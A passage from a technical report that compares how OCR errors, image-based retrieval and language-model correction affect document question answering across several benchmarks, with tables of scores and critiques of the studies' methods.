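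| Source of the text | Edit distance | Retrieval | Generation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected by people | 0 | 70.0 | 43.9 | 36.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.18 | 59.2 | 37.5 | 31.1 |
| MinerU | 0.24 | 50.1 | 36.7 | 30.0 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 0.28 | 55.8 | 35.8 | 29.6 |
| Marker | 0.28 | 56.6 | 35.9 | 29.5 |
| GOT | 0.27 | 45.4 | 27.8 | 24.6 |
| Nougat | 0.34 | 40.9 | 25.5 | 22.2 |

(The paper's main table gives Nougat an overall score of 14.5, but its scores for the separate types of question fit the 22.2 in the appendix.)

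The best OCR in this comparison lost 5.0 points, a retention of 0.86. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no current OCR system is good enough to build a high-quality document store, but their results suggest that OCR wasn't the weakest stage. With perfect text, having to search for the right page instead of being given it lowered the model's score by 7.8 points, from 43.9 to 36.1. Even 43.9 is far below 100. Some of that gap comes from the scoring, since a correct answer in different words loses points, but a better language model would probably have helped more than better OCR.

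The losses depend heavily on where the answer is. This table gives overall scores for two of the OCR systems.

| Evidence | Perfect text | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | MinerU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 45.0 | 40.6 | 41.4 |
| Tables | 34.6 | 31.1 | 28.5 |
| Formulas | 28.0 | 26.1 | 23.0 |
| Charts | 32.9 | 19.0 | 9.3 |
| Text split across columns or paragraphs | 18.7 | 8.8 | 17.8 |

Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input), extracted far more from charts than MinerU did. But MinerU, which analyses layout in a separate step, was much better at putting paragraphs in the right order. On newspapers, MinerU scored 25.6 overall and Qwen2.5-VL scored 17.4. A newspaper archive and a company with slide decks full of charts should therefore choose different software, even though the two systems' average scores differ by only about a point.

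### A low edit distance can mislead

GOT and Marker have almost the same edit distance, 0.27 and 0.28, but Marker's overall score is 5 points higher. Edit distance counts changed characters regardless of whether they are in the answer or a page footer.

Microsoft's commercial Azure OCR had the lowest edit distance of all, 0.17. Its overall score depended on which language model read the text.

| Source of the text | Read by Qwen2-7B | Read by Llama 3.1 8B |
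|---|---|---|
| Corrected by people | 36.2 | 35.9 |
| Azure | 33.8 | 24.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 31.5 | 30.7 |
| MinerU | 30.5 | 28.5 |

Azure was the best of the three OCR systems with one language model and the worst with the other, Llama. After looking at the output, Zhang and colleagues suspected that Azure's formatting tags caused Llama's poor results. A tester comparing OCR systems should therefore use the language model that will read the text in practice.

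This is an example of formatting noise, which Zhang and colleagues compare with semantic noise (recognition errors that change the content). To make semantic noise, they damaged page images with eight effects, such as blur, shadows and folds, and ran three OCR systems on them. They adjusted the effects until an annotator could no longer tell the artificial damage from real damage. To make formatting noise, they added and changed formatting in the perfect text. They measured both kinds by the share of questions whose evidence the noise had noticeably altered, so the two can be compared.

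When semantic noise affected more than 60% of the questions, most search methods and language models lost nearly half their performance. Formatting noise barely affected questions about plain text, but on tables, formulas and charts it caused losses of up to 12.7% for search and 9.1% for a language model reading the right page. Qwen2-72B, a larger model, lost only 7% when it read the right page. But it depended more on good search results than the small models did, so its overall score still fell.

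The best table format also differed between stages. HTML tables were the hardest to find by searching. Markdown tables were the hardest for the models to read, because Markdown can't represent merged cells. With Qwen2-72B and the better of the two search methods, Markdown still gave the best overall result, so a team that tested only the reading stage would have rejected the format that worked best in that pipeline.

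The main OCR systems and language models in OHRBench date from 2023 to early 2025, so current models would probably score higher. The questions are also tidier than real ones. When people rewrote 100 of them in their own words, the score with perfect text fell from 27.2 to 23.2, though the ranking of the OCR systems stayed the same.

### When the perfect text has errors

The reliability of a substitution test depends on the quality of its perfect text, and the MultiOCR-QA benchmark shows how that text can cause problems. The benchmark has about 60,000 questions on historical documents in English, French and German. Piryani and colleagues gave six language models each passage as raw OCR text and as a corrected version. The table shows how often Qwen2.5 72B's reply contained the correct answer.

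| Language | Mean CER | Corrected text | Raw OCR text | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 5.2% | 57.6% | 46.1% | 0.80 |
| English | 9.9% | 60.0% | 54.3% | 0.91 |
| German | 28.2% | 16.4% | 6.5% | 0.40 |

The English texts had almost twice the CER of the French ones, but the model's score fell only half as much. This is probably because the corrected English text, most of which came from a newspaper collection cleaned up by GPT-3.5, was not very accurate. Gemma 2 27B had a retention of 0.92 on the whole English set, but 0.80 on 513 questions whose text people had corrected by hand, which matches Qwen's retention in French. Errors in the corrected text lower the clean score, which makes OCR errors look less harmful than they are.

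The German results are even less trustworthy. Native speakers rated the correctness of the German answers 1.59 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.75 for English, which Piryani and colleagues attribute to the many errors left in the corrected text. Because the reference answers are so poor, the retention of 0.40 is not a reliable measure.

The measured loss also depends on the choice of score. Qwen's French replies lost less than 2% on BERTScore, which compares the general meaning of two texts, but they contained the correct answer 20% less often. Like the embedding scores in the 2024 typo study, BERTScore can stay high when a reply gets a name or date wrong.

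### Models that read the image directly

A vision-language model can answer directly from the scan, without an OCR stage that first reduces an unclear character to a single reading, such as a 7. The OCR-Robust benchmark, published by Cheng and colleagues in June 2026, allows a direct comparison. It has 812 questions, of which 330 are on structured images (charts, tables and geometry diagrams) and 482 are on documents and similar material (such as receipts, handwriting, street signs and screenshots). The 18 systems answered both sets with clean images and under 15 corrupted conditions, which covered five types of corruption at three severities each.

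Sixteen of the systems read the images directly. The other two were pipelines in which GPT-5.1 or Gemini-3-Flash, in its thinking mode, answered from text extracted by PaddleOCR-VL-1.5. Both models, since overtaken by newer ones, were also tested with the images. The last column is clean accuracy multiplied by worst-case retention.

| Questions | Model and input | Clean accuracy | Average retention | Worst-case retention | Lowest accuracy |
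|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | GPT-5.1, image | 60.6% | 0.99 | 0.88 | 53.4% |
| Documents | GPT-5.1, OCR text | 52.9% | 0.90 | 0.75 | 39.8% |
| Documents | Gemini, image | 79.1% | 1.00 | 0.93 | 73.7% |
| Documents | Gemini, OCR text | 65.2% | 0.94 | 0.80 | 51.9% |
| Structured | GPT-5.1, image | 49.7% | 0.93 | 0.76 | 37.9% |
| Structured | GPT-5.1, OCR text | 26.4% | 0.98 | 0.81 | 21.2% |
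| Structured | Gemini, image | 69.7% | 0.98 | 0.87 | 60.6% |
| Structured | Gemini, OCR text | 48.8% | 0.91 | 0.67 | 32.4% |

In all four comparisons, the model reading images directly under the worst corruption did better than the pipeline with clean images, though the margin for GPT-5.1 on documents was only half a point. This is strong evidence for reading images directly, at least with these models and this OCR software.

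The pipeline beats direct reading in only one result, GPT-5.1's worst-case retention on structured images, which is 0.81 with OCR text and 0.76 with the image. The pipeline's retention is probably high because many of its few correct answers never depended on the image. GPT-5.4 answered about 17% of all the benchmark's questions without the image, often because a geometry problem stated everything in words. If GPT-5.1 can do the same on the structured questions, correcting for guessing lowers the worst-case retention to 0.45 for the pipeline and 0.64 for direct reading.

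Cheng and colleagues suggest that poor text extraction may limit the pipelines' accuracy. They tested only one OCR program and never supplied perfect text, so they can't separate OCR errors from the language model's. However, their table shows that replacing GPT-5.1 with Gemini while keeping the same OCR program raised accuracy on clean structured images by 22 points, so the extracted text must have contained much information that GPT-5.1 did not use. The instructions told every model to give only the answer, which may have hurt GPT-5.1 more than a model that reasons before it replies.

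### Charts, reasoning and combined damage

Damage reduced accuracy more on structured images than on documents. Across the 18 systems, worst-case retention averaged 0.83 on documents and 0.68 on structured images. Color shift, which moves the red, green and blue layers of an image a few pixels apart, was one of the main causes. At its highest severity, several models lost more than 40% of their clean accuracy on structured images. A reader can often work out a blurred word from the rest of the sentence, but the height of a bar or the value in a table cell may appear only once.

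Cheng and colleagues tested three open models on the structured images. Asking a model to reason step by step before answering raised accuracy, but they conclude that it doesn't reliably improve robustness.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Worst-case retention | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 49.4% → 76.1% | 0.63 → 0.59 | 31% → 45% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 49.7% → 70.9% | 0.56 → 0.62 | 28% → 44% |
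| InternVL3.5-8B | 56.7% → 61.8% | 0.63 → 0.65 | 36% → 40% |

Their conclusion is right about retention, which fell slightly for one model and rose for the other two. But the lowest accuracy, calculated from their figures, rose for all three. On badly damaged charts, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model would answer 14 more questions in every 100 correctly with step-by-step reasoning, even though its retention fell.

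Real scans often have several faults at once. In a small trial on the document questions, Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on ten pairs of corruptions at medium severity. They divided the accuracy lost with each pair by the sum of the losses from each corruption alone, so a ratio above 1 means the combination does extra harm. Pixelation with snow had the highest ratio, 1.91. Together they lowered accuracy by 12.7 points, while their separate losses add up to about 6.6. Snow hides parts of some letters, and pixelation removes the fine detail that would help a reader guess the rest. The ratios for the other pairs ranged from 0.69 to 1.47, but many of them are based on losses of only a few points, so a handful of questions can change them a lot. A tester whose documents often combine two faults, such as a crease and poor lighting, should test that pair as its own condition.

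### Searching for pages by their image

A model can read a page image directly only if the system finds the right page first. Image-based retrieval finds pages without OCR. It divides each page image into small patches, turns each patch into an embedding, and compares these with an embedding of the question.

*Lost in OCR Translation?* (Most, Winjum and colleagues, 2025) compared an image-based system, ColQwen2, with two systems that searched OCR text. The test used 4,196 documents from the US Department of Energy, which annotators sorted into four levels of quality. The table shows how often the right document was among the first five results.

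| Quality | ColQwen2 (images) | Nougat OCR | Llama 3.2 OCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital original | 40.6% | 30.1% | 64.2% |
| Good scan | 35.7% | 43.0% | 65.3% |
| Imperfect scan | 30.0% | 40.9% | 61.0% |
| Badly degraded | 31.1% | 30.1% | 59.3% |

Llama's OCR text worked better than images at every level, although Most and colleagues had expected images to do better on poor scans. On a public benchmark whose examples ColQwen2 had seen in training, ColQwen2 scored 66.7% and both OCR systems scored 40.6%. Most and colleagues conclude that image-based search works well on the kind of material it was trained on and generalises less well to other documents.

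That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison favours OCR in two ways. First, the OCR model had 90 billion parameters, compared with 7 billion for ColQwen2. Second, a text-only model wrote the questions, so they must have come from extracted text, not from how the pages looked. On the public benchmark, the two OCR systems have identical scores to four decimal places on all four measures. This is very unlikely for two different programs and suggests a mistake in the table.

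The figures also don't isolate the effect of damage, because each quality level contains different documents. When Most and colleagues removed slides from the set, ColQwen2's score on digital originals fell to 28.3% and Llama's to 53.2%, so both systems did better on badly degraded pages than on perfect ones. A paired test, which compares clean and damaged copies of the same pages, would avoid this problem.

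In a smaller comparison in OHRBench, the same 7-billion-parameter model answered every question. The image-based system VisRAG scored 40.2 overall, and a system using Qwen2.5-VL's OCR text scored 40.6. VisRAG was better on charts (30.6 against 22.7) and slightly better on tables (40.3 against 38.9), but worse on plain text (50.7 against 54.1). A mixed system could therefore search the OCR text and then show the model the page image, especially when the answer is in a chart.

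Reading images directly also makes a system harder to test and audit, because it produces no intermediate text to inspect. Models can still guess, too. Ehrmann and colleagues cite evidence that damaged images can make vision-language models report text that isn't there. For an invoice total, a system could compare the model's reading with the OCR text and send any disagreement to a person. This check misses errors that the two readings share, and a smudge may cause the same error in both.

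### Correction by a language model

If the images are unavailable or too expensive to process again, a language model can try to correct the OCR text before anything else uses it. Ehrmann and colleagues ran a competition on this task in 2026, using books and newspapers from the 17th to the 20th century. The error rate in the table is similar to CER but cannot exceed 100%. The preference score is the share of texts a system improved minus the share it made worse.

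| System | Error rate | Preference score |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 2.26% | 0 |
| L3i (fine-tuned Qwen3-14B) | 1.76% | 0.36 |
| BLOCR (prompted DeepSeek and Gemma 3) | 1.06% | 0.70 |
| BnF-Mistral (best run) | 0.50% | 0.90 |

Correction works on historical prose. The winning system, which was further trained on about 80 billion tokens of old documents, removed more than three quarters of the errors. It also used a second check to flag suspicious corrections and then retried them, which reduced the share of flagged texts from 42% to 6%.

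The gain was larger when the text was worse. On the most damaged set of German book pages, the best system lowered the error rate from 5.46% to 0.82%. On nearly clean pages it lowered the rate only from 0.40% to 0.29%, since there was little to fix and every unnecessary change was a new error. One competitor, a prompted Qwen3-8B, improved many more French texts than it harmed but still raised their error rate from 1.76% to 1.85%, so it must have damaged a few of them badly.

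Small language models seem to be the main danger. *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* (2026) tested how well language models corrected OCR output from 94 newspaper snippets. The best combination of OCR and language model reached a character error rate (CER) of 1.53%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.7 Max gave the most consistent improvements, but Qwen3 32B raised the CER of Apple's OCR from 3.66% to 4.80%, mostly by adding text that wasn't in the snippets.

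Fewer character errors don't always lead to better answers. Piryani and colleagues had Gemma 2 27B correct English OCR text before answering the 513 questions that had hand-corrected references.

| Text given to the model | Answer matches exactly | Reply contains the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected by people | 16.8% | 58.1% |
| Raw OCR | 9.4% | 46.2% |
| Corrected by Gemma | 12.3% | 43.1% |

The paper reports that correction raised every score, but the share of replies containing the right answer fell by 3 points. That is about 16 questions, roughly the same as the gain in exact matches, so the experiment shows no clear benefit. Correcting the answer instead of the text was worse on both measures, probably because the model no longer had the passage to guide it.

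### Undoing the bad corrections

In *Rewrite, Then Veto*, Fonseca Cacho (2026) tried to keep a language model's good corrections and undo the rest. The model rewrites the whole text. A program then lines up the rewrite with the OCR text and splits the differences into small edits, and a second, much smaller model keeps or reverses each one. If the rewrite changes "tbe" to "the" and an old spelling to a modern one, the small model should keep only the first change.

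The method lowered error rates in the output of all five language models in the main test, by 0.26 to 0.44 percentage points. It also helped three of the four competition teams. But it raised the winning system's error rate from 0.50% to 0.65%, because most of that system's edits were correct, including most of the ones the filter reversed. A filter like this needs to be tested with the same corrector it will be used with.

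A language model can fail to correct OCR errors even when it is told where they are. In a preliminary experiment, Fonseca Cacho marked the exact location of every error and asked Qwen3-8B to replace only those parts. The error rate rose from 2.75% to 5.62%. Of the 3,261 replacements that changed the text, only 331 were correct, and many others repeated words from the text that followed. Letting the same model rewrite the whole passage and then undoing every change outside the marked errors lowered the rate to 2.29%.

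Old prose is relatively easy to correct because the surrounding words usually reveal the right one. "Harlow Papor" is almost certainly "Harlow Paper", but nothing in an invoice number shows whether a digit should be 1 or 7. A language model may still replace an impossible value with a possible one, as with the receipt whose unreadable date became 7/02/2018. An average over all characters can hide these substitutions because invoices contain far more letters than critical digits.

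A test of correction should therefore count fields by the same three outcomes as the test of damaged records. These invented figures are for 1,000 fields from damaged invoices.

| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 900 | 945 |
| Visibly malformed, so flagged | 80 | 15 |
| Plausible but wrong | 20 | 40 |

Accuracy rises from 90% to 94.5%, but the number of silent errors doubles. At the earlier prices of €5 for a review and €200 for a silent error, the total cost rises from €4,400 to €8,075. The company could keep most of the benefit by letting the model correct ordinary words but not numbers, dates or account details. It could try to resolve those using the line items, the original order or a second look at the scan, and send any that remain unresolved to a person.
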